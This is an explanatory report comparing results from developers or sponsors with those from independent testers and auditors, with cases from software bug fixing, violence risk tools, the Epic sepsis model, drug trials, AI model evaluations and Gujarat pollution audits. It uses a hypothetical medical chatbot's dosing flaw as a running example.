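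The earlier calculation of how flaws are lost between finding and fixing used invented rates, with developers fixing 60% of outsiders' reports and 95% of insiders'. The ratio between those rates is the same as at company C, but the gap was smaller at company A.

### Why developers' reports did better

Some of the unfixed reports did not need fixing, such as duplicates, misunderstandings and problems that nobody could reproduce. If about a quarter of the testers' reports at company A were of these kinds and none of the developers' were, the same share of each group's valid reports would have been fixed. Managers also told the researchers that specialist testers find many flaws, not all of which matter much to users.

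But importance can't be the whole explanation. Company A's developers reported flaws with lower priority ratings than any other group of employees, yet they had the best record of getting them fixed. Sales staff and consultants at company C gave the flaws they reported the highest severity ratings, but this didn't raise their fix rate.

Developers' reports may also be fixed more often because developers fix some of them themselves. They fixed 104 of their own reports at company B and 60 at company C, or 25% and 21% of all the reports developers filed. Without those cases, company B still fixed about 76% of its developers' reports. Company C fixed about 46%, compared with 36% of the consultants'. This calculation is biased against developers because it excludes only reports that were fixed.

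The managers had other explanations. One said developers often know how to fix a flaw by the time they report it. Another thought that developers work on the newest code, where some flaws have to be fixed before any other work can continue. None believed that developers were doing favours for their friends.

The importance ratings were unreliable. Some people at company A thought that colleagues sometimes used a high rating to win resources for their own projects, and company C's representatives thought that some employees overrated the flaws they reported. Company B reduced the problem by agreeing on ratings in a weekly meeting. In the Lucent inspections, the code's author had much influence over what counted as a true defect, which creates a temptation to play down flaws. A meeting of finders and fixers at the chatbot company could limit both overrating and underrating, provided that neither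 side can overrule the other.

### Distance inside Microsoft

Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues studied the same problem at Microsoft, a much larger company, in *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed*. They analysed bug reports for Windows Vista and Windows 7 and surveyed 358 employees. Bugs were more likely to get fixed if their reporter had a better reputation, or if the people who handled them were on the same team and worked near one another.

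Bugs were fixed most often when the reporter was also the first person assigned to them, and less often the further apart the reporter and assignee were in the organisation. The fix rate also depended on whether the reporter was a permanent employee.

These comparisons come close to isolating the effect of the handover. The database contains only bugs that someone has already found and reported, so any difference in fix rates must arise afterwards. Some of that difference may still come from the bugs themselves, because people in distant departments may be more likely to report problems that arise where two components meet, and those problems may be harder to fix whoever reports them.

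A reporter's reputation is similarly ambiguous. Developers may reasonably prioritize someone whose earlier reports were clear and correct, but a newcomer reporting one serious flaw has no record. The university researcher who finds two dangerous phrasings in the chatbot is in this position. Her best substitute for a reputation is probably the exact wording, which the developer can check in a minute.

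In later work on Windows Vista, Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues (2011) examined why employees pass bug reports from one person to another. They identified five main reasons: finding the root cause, establishing who owns the code, poor reports, difficulty choosing a fix, and balancing workloads. Better reports from finders could prevent some of these handovers. But passing a report on often helped to identify the best person to fix the bug, so a long chain of handovers doesn't necessarily mean the company wasted time.

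A delay in fixing a bug can do harm even if the bug is eventually fixed. *Mea culpa* (2021) compared how developers fix simple bugs in their own code and in other people's. Someone other than the bug's author fixed 44.3% of the bugs. The median time to a fix was less than a day when developers fixed their own bugs and 148 days when someone else did.

The 147-day difference doesn't measure how much separation delays fixes. An author often notices a mistake minutes after making it, while a colleague may not come across the code for months. If the time is measured from when the bug enters the code, much of the 148 days may pass before anyone knows about it. Authors also catch some bugs within hours, which leaves the longer-lived ones for others to fix.

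Authors' fixes tended to be part of larger sets of changes, which varied enormously in size. Authors may often have corrected a bug while doing other work on the same code. This is efficient, but a fix among hundreds of changed lines is harder for anyone else to check.

### Teams that work without testers

If handovers lose so much, a company might do better to abolish them. In *Quality Experience*, Prechelt, Schmeisky and Zieris (2016) investigated why some successful teams have no separate testers. They interviewed and observed three teams that each built part of a commercial web portal. Two teams belonged to the same company, and only one of them had testers. The third, at another company, had none.

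In their explanation, a team that can release a new version whenever it likes soon learns from actual use whether the version works. It can then fix problems so quickly that it doesn't need testers to catch them first. Automated tests check each version before release. The developers also feel responsible for what happens, so they work more carefully and produce fewer defects.

Prechelt and colleagues concluded that, for these products, handing work to separate testers seemed to hamper this feedback more than it helped quality. The term "quality experience" came from a member of the team that had testers. In *Grounded Theory Methodology (1)*, a set of lecture slides on the research method, Prechelt quotes a remark about pushing work into a pipeline and knowing that it will come back if there are issues. Prechelt points out that defective work sometimes does not come back. A developer who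 relies on someone else to catch mistakes later may therefore take less care and still release the flaw.

This is a plausible account of how separation could make a product worse, but the evidence is thin. The researchers built their theory from three teams and did not test it on others. Schmeisky, who did most of the work for a master's thesis, began with a good idea of what to look for and focused on "quality experience" early. According to the slides, people in interviews also misremember events and rationalise them afterwards. Developers who enjoy working without testers may sincerely believe that it makes them more careful, even if it doesn't.

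### When the harm is late or falls on someone else

Prechelt and colleagues limit their conclusion to suitable kinds of product with a modular design, where developers can change one part without disturbing the rest. A web shop suits the approach because a broken payment button costs the company money immediately, and because most customers can try again later.

The flaw in the dosing timetable takes much longer to notice. Suppose the shop's flaw and the chatbot's flaw each affect 100 people a day, and both teams can repair a flaw within minutes of hearing about it. The shop notices the missing orders after two hours, when the flaw has affected about eight customers. The chatbot company receives its first report of serious bleeding after 30 days, because the bleeding takes time to develop and the patient's doctor doesn't immediately connect it with the chatbot. By then, 3,000 people have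 received the unsafe timetable, and the speed of the repair makes almost no difference to them.

The chatbot's developers may also feel less responsible than the shop's because they never hear from most of the people they harm. A patient in hospital is unlikely to file a bug report. When customers do complain, the company's response can depend on how much money the flaw costs it. At company A, where payment often depended on delivering working features, the chief executive sometimes demanded an immediate repair so that an invoice could go out. Its customers' reports had one of the highest fix rates and the shortest repair times. At company B, customers' reports mostly concerned problems with new versions that didn't affect billing or contracts. Those reports had low priority and a low fix rate.

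A comparison of two companies can't establish that money was the reason, but it suggests that developers feel most responsible for flaws that also hurt their employer. When flaws hurt patients or the public, ordinary use reveals them too late, and a separate finder can report them sooner. A pharmacist who tests the chatbot before release could report the dosing timetable on the first day. The developers still have to act on the report, and the fix rates for specialist testers are a reason not to assume they will.

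Testers may also be losing the formal power to insist on fixes. *Exploring Emotional Intelligence in Software Testing* (2026) starts from the premise that when developers write and own the tests, testers can no longer hold software back until it passes, so their influence depends largely on relationships. This fits the Windows results, in which reputation and closeness mattered, but neither the premise nor those results show that testers' influence has declined. An outside red team has fewer such relationships, so it may need a contractual right to a response.

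AI could strain this handover further by producing code faster than people can check it. If a team's output doubles while its reviewers' hours stay the same, the reviewers must spend half as long on each change or let a queue build up. Having another AI model review the code would ease the time shortage, but the two models may miss the same flaws.

### Nobody assigned the roles at random

Company A had testers because it needed a reliable main version on which to base its customers' projects. The testers spent much of their time rechecking existing features, and their test cases lagged behind new features, while developers worked on newer code. The testers may have had fewer reports fixed because they were searching older parts of the product, where the company could tolerate the flaws. If the two groups had swapped jobs, the testers might have had the higher fix rate.

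Prechelt and colleagues set out to explain the success of teams without testers, so their three cases can't show how often dropping testers fails. Suppose ten teams dismiss their testers, and six get such poor results that they rehire them. A researcher who later looks for successful teams without testers will find the other four and hear convincing accounts of why the arrangement works.

The defect databases also contain only reported flaws, so they can't be used to calculate any group's detection rate. The three-company researchers had no record of how many hours each group spent testing, so a salesperson who found five flaws in an afternoon may have been better at finding them than a tester who found 50 in a year.

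A company could answer part of the question with little effort by hiding the reporter's name and department, on a random selection of reports, from the developers who decide what to fix. If outsiders' reports were fixed more often with the names hidden, the outsiders' distance from the developers or their reputation had been preventing some repairs. If not, the company should look at what the outsiders were reporting and how clearly they described it.

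## Developers' own results compared with outsiders' results

A hospital considering buying the medical chatbot can't search it for flaws as thoroughly as the maker can, so it has to rely partly on the maker's own test. If the maker reports that 99% of the chatbot's answers are safe, and the hospital then runs a test and gets 93%, the six-point difference is an authorship effect. Researchers have measured gaps like this for psychiatric checklists, medical prediction models, drugs and a few AI systems.

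The maker may have marked the chatbot's answers too leniently, but at least four other explanations could explain the gap. The hospital's patients may be older and take more medicines than the people in the maker's test. The maker may have adjusted the chatbot until it did well on one set of questions, in which case its score would drop on any new set, whoever ran the test. The maker's staff may be better at using the chatbot, for example because they always type in a patient's full list of medicines. Or the maker may have run several tests and published the best result. If the true rate is 95% and the maker runs six tests of 200 questions each, the highest score will typically be about 97%, even if the maker marks every answer correctly.

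The hospital would respond differently to each of these explanations. If the cause is a gap in skill, it could train its staff. If its patients are unusual, the maker's figure is true but describes other people. If the maker marked leniently or published selectively, the hospital would have reason to distrust the maker's next report as well.

### Violence risk tools tested by their designers

Psychiatric hospitals, prisons and probation services use standard checklists to judge whether a person is likely to become violent. The designers of a checklist often test it themselves, and they may also earn money from its manuals, training courses and expert testimony. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) covers published and unpublished tests of the nine most common checklists. The 83 studies included 104 samples and 30,165 people, of whom 31% offended during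 an average follow-up of about four and a half years. A designer of the checklist co-wrote the research on 12 of the samples, and independent researchers studied the other 92.

Singh and colleagues measured accuracy with the *diagnostic odds ratio*:

odds ratio = (odds that the tool flags a person who later offends) ÷ (odds that it flags a person who doesn't)

A useless tool has an odds ratio of 1. In the main comparison of the 94 samples with suitable data, the odds ratio was 6.22 in designers' studies (95% confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26) and 3.08 in independent ones (2.45 to 3.88). Suppose a tool flags 60 of every 100 people who later offend. It would also wrongly flag about 19 of every 100 people who don't, using the designers' ratio, or about 33 using the independent one. Some of the people wrongly flagged could stay locked up as a result.

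However, the two groups of studies covered different mixes of tools. Of the 92 independent samples, 37 involved tools for which the review had no designers' samples. Most of these 37 used a personality checklist that was not designed to predict violence. The review had too few designers' studies to compare the results tool by tool.

An earlier review, by Blair and colleagues in 2008, is less open to this objection because it covered only three tools. According to Singh and colleagues, it found that the correlation between a tool's predictions and later offending was 0.37 (0.33 to 0.41) when a designer of the tool was among the researchers and 0.28 (0.26 to 0.31) when none was. But Blair and colleagues left out unpublished studies and counted some groups of offenders more than once. Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had helped to design two of the three tools, corrected both problems for those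 two and reported that designers and independent researchers got similar results. A master's thesis supervised by designers of other tools also found no difference.

Reviews of the authorship effect seem to show the effect themselves, since the two that found nothing were written by tool designers or their student. Those two may still be right, but neither properly tested whether the difference was statistically significant, and Singh and colleagues found a gap after including unpublished work and removing the double counting.

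Singh and colleagues' result also has weaknesses. The tools sort people into low, moderate and high risk, and the main comparison counted both moderate and high risk as a flag. When the researchers counted only high risk, they found no clear authorship effect (p = 0.31).

They also checked whether designers had tested their tools on more suitable people. After they adjusted for the type of offence and the sample's ethnic make-up and average age, the gap between designers' and outsiders' results was only borderline significant (p = 0.08), and they suggest that these differences may explain some of it. Their figures give little support for that, because the adjustment slightly raised the estimated gap, from 0.83 to 1.02 on the scale they used. The margin of error grew by more, which left the estimate too imprecise to settle the matter.

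Greater skill is harder to dismiss as an explanation, since designers know their tool well and may train assessors more carefully. Singh and colleagues found that neither assessors' training nor their agreement with each other explained the effect, but training was reported for only 37 of the 104 samples. The designers' results also varied no more than chance would produce, whereas chance did not account for 82% of the variation among independent results. We would expect this pattern if designers always used the tool as intended and other people often didn't, but also if designers didn't publish their disappointing results.

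Singh and colleagues report that the effect was specific to journal articles, which would fit selective publication. But only two of the designers' samples came from outside journals, too few to show that the effect disappears in unpublished work, and their odds ratio was even higher, at 8.73 (interval 2.06 to 36.94). Among independent researchers, journal articles and unpublished studies gave almost identical ratios, 3.09 and 3.07, so there is no sign that journals were rejecting these researchers' poor results.

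In 25 of the 83 studies, a designer or translator of the tool was among the researchers. None of the 25 included a statement disclosing this, although six of the 16 journals involved asked authors to declare conflicts of interest.

### The same authors with new patients

Designers and independent researchers usually study different groups of people. *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* (2015) comes closer to separating the effect of who does the research from the effect of who is studied. It followed 127 newly published models that predict medical outcomes and recorded the results when researchers tested them on patients outside the original study.

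The review measured accuracy by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

The median fall in AUC on new patients was 0.05. When at least one of the original authors took part in the new test, the fall was 0.04 (p = 0.009). When entirely different people ran it, the fall was 0.05 (p < 0.001). AUC fell almost as much when an author was there to use the model properly and had a strong reason to want a good result. The two groups contain different models, so the 0.01 difference is too small to attribute to authorship.

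The AUC fell by at least 0.03 for 19 models and did not rise by that much for any. If the new patients were simply different, the AUC should have risen that much for some models. The lack of similar rises suggests that the first AUCs were too high, as happens when a model fits coincidences in the data its makers used to build it. For example, a team with records of 50 heart attacks and 30 possible warning signs will probably find a few signs that fit those 50 patients by luck, and can report the resulting AUC in good faith.

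Tuning of this kind can't explain much of the gap for violence risk tools, because Singh and colleagues excluded studies in which researchers had calibrated the tools. The two reviews therefore suggest different causes. In medical prediction, new data alone accounts for most of the drop in performance, while designers of violence risk tools got better results than outsiders even on new samples.

### A sepsis alarm with an AUC of 0.87, 0.62 or 0.47

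More than half of American hospitals use electronic records from Epic Systems, which also sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it about every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63 (0.62 to 0.64). It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552), while raising an alert in 18% of all stays.

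Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports two of Epic's objections to the study: the researchers had set a low threshold for alerts and had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. The threshold was within Epic's recommended range. More importantly, the threshold affects the number of alerts but not the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Tuning could matter more, but *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes the model's first version as having fixed coefficients. If so, a hospital could change little except the threshold.

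Epic also said that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The Michigan researchers had reported the same 183 as evidence against the model, because those patients made up only 7% of the patients with sepsis. Both descriptions are accurate, and since the model triggered alerts in 6,971 stays, the hospital would have had to respond in about 38 stays for each of the 183 patients. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) adds that Epic pointed to a Colorado study in which the model did better than the hospital system's existing warning score. A model with an AUC of 0.63 may well have done so, depending on how poorly the existing score performed.

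Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed mainly over what counts as predicting sepsis. Epic had identified cases from hospital bills and dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. The researchers used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

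Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much this choice matters. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The model takes the order into account and raises the patient's score at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 1:00. The model has predicted sepsis 45 minutes early without giving the doctor any new information.

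Kamran and colleagues scored the first version of the model in three ways on 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to the patient's discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment. Earlier predictions are based on less information, which may explain part of the drop. With the same model and the same hospital's records, the team could have published a figure above Epic's or one far below it.

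Epic's results and outsiders' results mostly agreed on the second version, which Epic released in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that Epic started work on it in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, and switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, using the same definition. Andrew Wong was also first author of the critical Michigan study.

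| Version | Who tested it and how | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| 1 | Michigan researchers, 2021 | 0.63 |
| 1 | Kamran and colleagues, all predictions until discharge | 0.87 |
| 1 | Kamran and colleagues, before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 |
| 1 | Kamran and colleagues, before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 |
| 1 | Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 |
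| 2 | Epic, three sites | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| 2 | Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 0.82 to 0.92 |

The gap between Epic's figures and outsiders' figures closed with the new version, once both sides used the same definition and each hospital had tuned the model to its own past patients. This fits differences in definition and population better than it fits Epic inflating its figures, in which case the gap should have persisted. However, Epic may also have been more careful with its new figure after the bad publicity.

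The results agree partly because the researchers followed Epic's instructions. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, these were 30% of all sepsis cases. The researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of the total. At that threshold, between 74% and 87% of the patients with an alert did not have sepsis. A developer's AUC can therefore be accurate and still give a hospital unrealistic expectations of the product.

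Outsiders' results also differ from one another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outsiders' AUCs for the first version of Epic's sepsis model range from 0.47 to 0.83. Some of that variation comes from how the model was scored, and some from differences between patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a nine-hospital comparison in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common. Reading only one outside study could therefore have misled a hospital about as badly as reading only Epic's leaflet.

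### Company money in drug trials

Medicine has by far the most evidence on whether an interested party gets better results. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed studies that compared company-sponsored trials of drugs and medical devices with trials funded by other sources. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials. A sponsor may leave the testing to outside doctors, so sponsorship is a looser tie than authorship.

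Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (1.17 to 1.37), according to online posts about the review collected by Altmetric, which tracks mentions of research. If 50 of every 100 independent trials favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would.

Lundh and colleagues conclude that the flaws covered by standard bias checks, such as poor methods of assigning patients to treatments, can't explain the difference. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival in an otherwise well-run trial, or leave an unfavourable trial unpublished, and neither choice would lower the trial's score on these checks. Some of the difference may also be innocent, since companies have reason to pay for large trials mainly when a product already looks promising.

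The review also found, from six papers that examined this, that sponsored studies' conclusions were less likely to agree with their own results, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies (0.70 to 0.98). This is harder to explain innocently. Different patients, better skill and a promising product could all improve a study's results, but would not explain why its conclusions depart from them. The researchers, or the company behind them, must have described the results differently.

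Newer figures suggest that involving outsiders in just one step, the data analysis, may not help much. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 highly cited trials with company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. The share was 93% when only company employees had analysed the data and 87% in the other trials, a difference that could be due to chance. Successful trials probably attract more citations, which would make all these percentages higher than in trials generally.

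### AI developers' tests and their omissions

Researchers who propose a defence for an AI system usually test it themselves, and outsiders who test it later have often found it much less effective. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine published defences for image classifiers (programs that label pictures) and broke six completely and one partly. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 more and broke all of them. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models and broke most of them.

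These gaps are much larger than a few hundredths of AUC, and luck or an unusual set of pictures is unlikely to explain why a defence fails completely. Most likely, the outsiders were better at attacking or tried harder. A designer's skill at using a violence checklist raises its score, but testing a defence means trying to break it, so the tester's skill lowers the score. The people who built the defence may not be the best at breaking it. A safety score from a developer's red team also measures how well a system withstands attack, so a skilled outsider is likely to lower it even if the developer was completely honest.

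A result that a company never publishes can't be compared with anyone else's. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. It covered seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. On each topic, a report or source scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for results that readers could properly understand.

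In scores for how much detail a report gives, developers' own evaluations averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64. These scores can't show whether developers' results were too favourable. The comparison is also not quite fair to developers. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside studies topic by topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers and some public leaderboards. A developer's report got a zero for every topic it skipped, but an outside study of bias can't have got zeros for the six topics it ignored, or the outsiders' average could not have reached 2.64. Some of the researchers had built models or published evaluations in the sample.

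The changes over time are more informative because they show how developers' reporting differs from their own past practice. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early language models but only vaguely for its most recent release, and Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. The companies had produced these figures before, so difficulty can't be the main reason they stopped.

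Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One said that companies see the environment as a touchy subject and report nothing rather than look bad. Another said that their company plays down bias in the current political climate. Insiders rarely describe selective publication like this, though ten interviews can't show how common the practice is.

Outsiders can fill only some of these gaps. They can test a public model for bias without anyone's permission, but only the developer knows how much electricity the training used or what it paid the people who labelled the data. Developers evaluated those workers' conditions in just 8% of their release reports, and outsiders published almost nothing about them. Separating the evaluator from the developer doesn't help when only the developer has the evidence. The same problem affects companies' overall judgments of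 risk, which METR, an independent evaluator, has begun to review.

### What each comparison can rule out

None of these studies separates all five explanations, but most of them count against at least one.

| Explanation | Evidence that it matters | Evidence that it isn't the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| Different people or definitions in the test | Outsiders' AUCs for one sepsis model run from 0.47 to 0.83 | The gap for violence risk tools did not shrink after Singh and colleagues adjusted for offence, ethnicity and age |
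| Tuning to the first dataset | Medical models lost 0.04 of AUC on new patients even with an original author involved | Singh and colleagues left out calibration studies and still found a gap |
| Selective publication | Developers told Reuel and colleagues that companies avoid awkward topics | Luck can't explain defences that fail completely |
| Skill in using the product | Designers' results for violence risk tools were unusually consistent | Training and agreement among assessors did not account for the gap, where researchers had recorded them |
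| Bias | Sponsored studies' conclusions match their results less often | Epic's figures for its second sepsis model agree with outsiders' |

Differences in patients and definitions have the best evidence for a large effect. Outsiders' AUC results differ from one another by 0.36, so a gap of 0.13 between a maker and one outsider is weak evidence that the maker did anything wrong. But the maker chooses which definition to use. Epic's way of deciding when sepsis began was defensible, and it also made the product look better. A company that always picks the most favorable of several defensible measures will report inflated results without saying anything false, and an outsider who repeats the test with the same measure will confirm them.

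Bias in marking is hard to isolate because makers and outsiders almost never judge the same evidence. The hospital and the chatbot's maker could easily arrange to do so. They would randomly split a fresh set of questions in half, each put one half to the chatbot, and then both mark all the answers without knowing who had asked. If the maker's staff gave the same answers higher marks than the pharmacists did, the maker would be marking more kindly. If both sides gave higher marks to the answers the maker's staff had obtained, the staff would be better at questioning the chatbot. The two sides would also have to announce the test before running it, to guard against selective publication.

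Most products never get an outside test. Entirely different authors had tested only 22 of the 127 medical prediction models in the 2015 review, and a new model had a 16% chance of such a test within five years. Outside evaluations of AI's social impacts mostly cover American models, followed by Chinese ones, which Reuel and colleagues attribute mainly to the models' popularity. The known gaps between developers' and outsiders' results therefore come from products that somebody chose to retest. The typical gap is smaller than the published ones if researchers tend to retest products with suspicious results, but larger if makers of weak products are better at keeping outsiders away.

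## Checkers paid by the checked, and finders who sell the repair

Outside testers usually need someone to pay them, and who pays can affect what they report. Suppose the medical chatbot's maker hires an auditor, who discovers that the chatbot will hand out the dosing timetable. If she hopes for another contract next year, she has a reason to call the flaw minor. If the maker instead hires a firm that also sells retraining, that firm has a reason to call the same flaw serious and recommend retraining, whether or not the chatbot needs it.

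A checker that depends on the company it checks will therefore tend to report too little, while a finder that profits from repairs will tend to report too much. Either bias can also affect the search. For example, an auditor who expects to deliver good news has little reason to look hard.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on checkers paid by those they check comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required factories that could pollute heavily to get a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution on three visits and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

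*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the audit results unreliable. Factories said they paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about $800. Many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

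Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of the factories to follow new rules for two years and left the others under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these *back-checks* earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

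Near the end of the experiment, the colleges back-checked factories under the old rules. The legal limit for dust and other particles from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of these factories met the limit, including 73% that were between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. They also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a number just below the limit without measuring anything.

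The table uses Duflo and colleagues' estimates for eight air and water pollutants.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

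In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. The reform therefore did not produce this result just by attracting more honest auditors. The same firms knew how to report high pollution and did so when their income no longer depended on the factory.

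About six months after the last audits, a survey of all the factories found that pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, reports this as a 28% reduction. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for much of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

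The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because most of the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's power in under 10% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit, and in over 70% when they found more than ten times the limit. An honest audit of the medical chatbot would likewise protect patients only if somebody could make the company act on it.

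Duflo and colleagues evaluated a reform they had designed, which calls for some caution because designers often get better results than outsiders. But they assigned the factories at random and had the colleges take most of the measurements, so they had less room to favour their own idea than the designer of a violence checklist usually has.

### What each change may have added

The experiment gives only some clues about how much each change contributed, because 473 factories were too few to test the changes separately.

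The bonuses began in the second year. Auditors under the new rules then reported about 0.26 standard deviations more pollution, after their reported levels had fallen during the first year. Levels reported under the old rules stayed flat. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had also just used the first year's readings to show auditors how they would score accuracy, and had assigned auditors to factories again. The bonuses can't explain the whole improvement, because auditors' reports had already become more honest in the first year.

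The evidence on back-checks is more tentative. When a college back-checked a factory under the old rules, where audit firms did not expect back-checks, the firm that had audited it became more accurate at other factories under those rules. Back-checks had no such effect under the new rules, where firms expected them.

Higher pay probably mattered mainly because auditors could not do $800 of work for $480. The average fee rose by slightly less than Duflo and colleagues' estimate of the extra cost of taking the measurements. Money alone also didn't make the audit firms honest, since those working under both systems kept misreporting at factories that paid them directly. But a higher fee may have given auditors more to lose if the regulator caught them cheating.

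The case for random assignment is only an argument, although a good one. If factories could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would get more work, and a one-in-five chance of a back-check might not outweigh that incentive. If auditors were assigned at random but never back-checked, they could collect the fee without visiting the factory, or take a bribe from it.

The regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and factories pay a fixed price. Duflo and colleagues estimated that their version cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that auditors and back-checkers might learn to collude over a longer period.

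Some proposals for AI would also pay auditors from a common fund, but back-checks may be harder to copy. They worked in Gujarat because a second engineer could take the same reading at the same chimney a few days later. A second tester could ask the medical chatbot a sample of the auditor's questions, provided the company hadn't changed it since. An auditor's opinion that the company's safety staff have enough authority would be much harder to back-check, because two honest auditors could disagree.

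### Accountants who also sell advice

Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, and some accounting firms sell consulting to the companies they audit. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. An auditor in Andersen's position could lose both incomes by refusing to approve the accounts. If its consultants designed the client's accounting system, it may also have to criticise its own work.

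In 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred American accounting firms from selling some services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems, to the public companies they audit. They could still sell others, such as most tax advice, if the client's audit committee approved. Duflo and colleagues note that the act also created a body to oversee auditors, but did not force companies to change auditors regularly, as three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission had recommended. Clients therefore kept their choice of auditor, which Gujarat's reform abolished.

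Studies disagree about how much harm the consulting did. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson reported in 2002 that companies which paid their auditors relatively more for other services showed more signs of managing their profits, such as narrowly beating forecasts. That year, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no evidence that these fees made auditors less willing to warn that a struggling client might fail. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) examined companies that later had to correct their accounts and did not find that they had paid their auditors more for designing financial systems.

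These studies measured different things. An auditor might tolerate flattering profit figures but still refuse to stay silent about a likely bankruptcy, where the risk of a lawsuit is greater. None of the measures is as direct as a back-check, because nobody re-audits a random sample of companies to find out what the auditors should have reported. Companies also choose how much consulting to buy. A company in a complicated merger may need more advice and make more accounting errors, even if its auditor is honest.

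Consulting for a company can also help an auditor find more errors while making the auditor less willing to report them. Suppose an ordinary auditor finds 50 of 100 errors in a company's accounts and reports 90% of them. Another auditor, who knows the company better from consulting work, finds 60 but reports only 75% to protect the consulting income. Both report 45 errors. A researcher who compared the two totals would conclude that consulting made no difference, although the consultant withheld 15 errors and the ordinary auditor withheld five.

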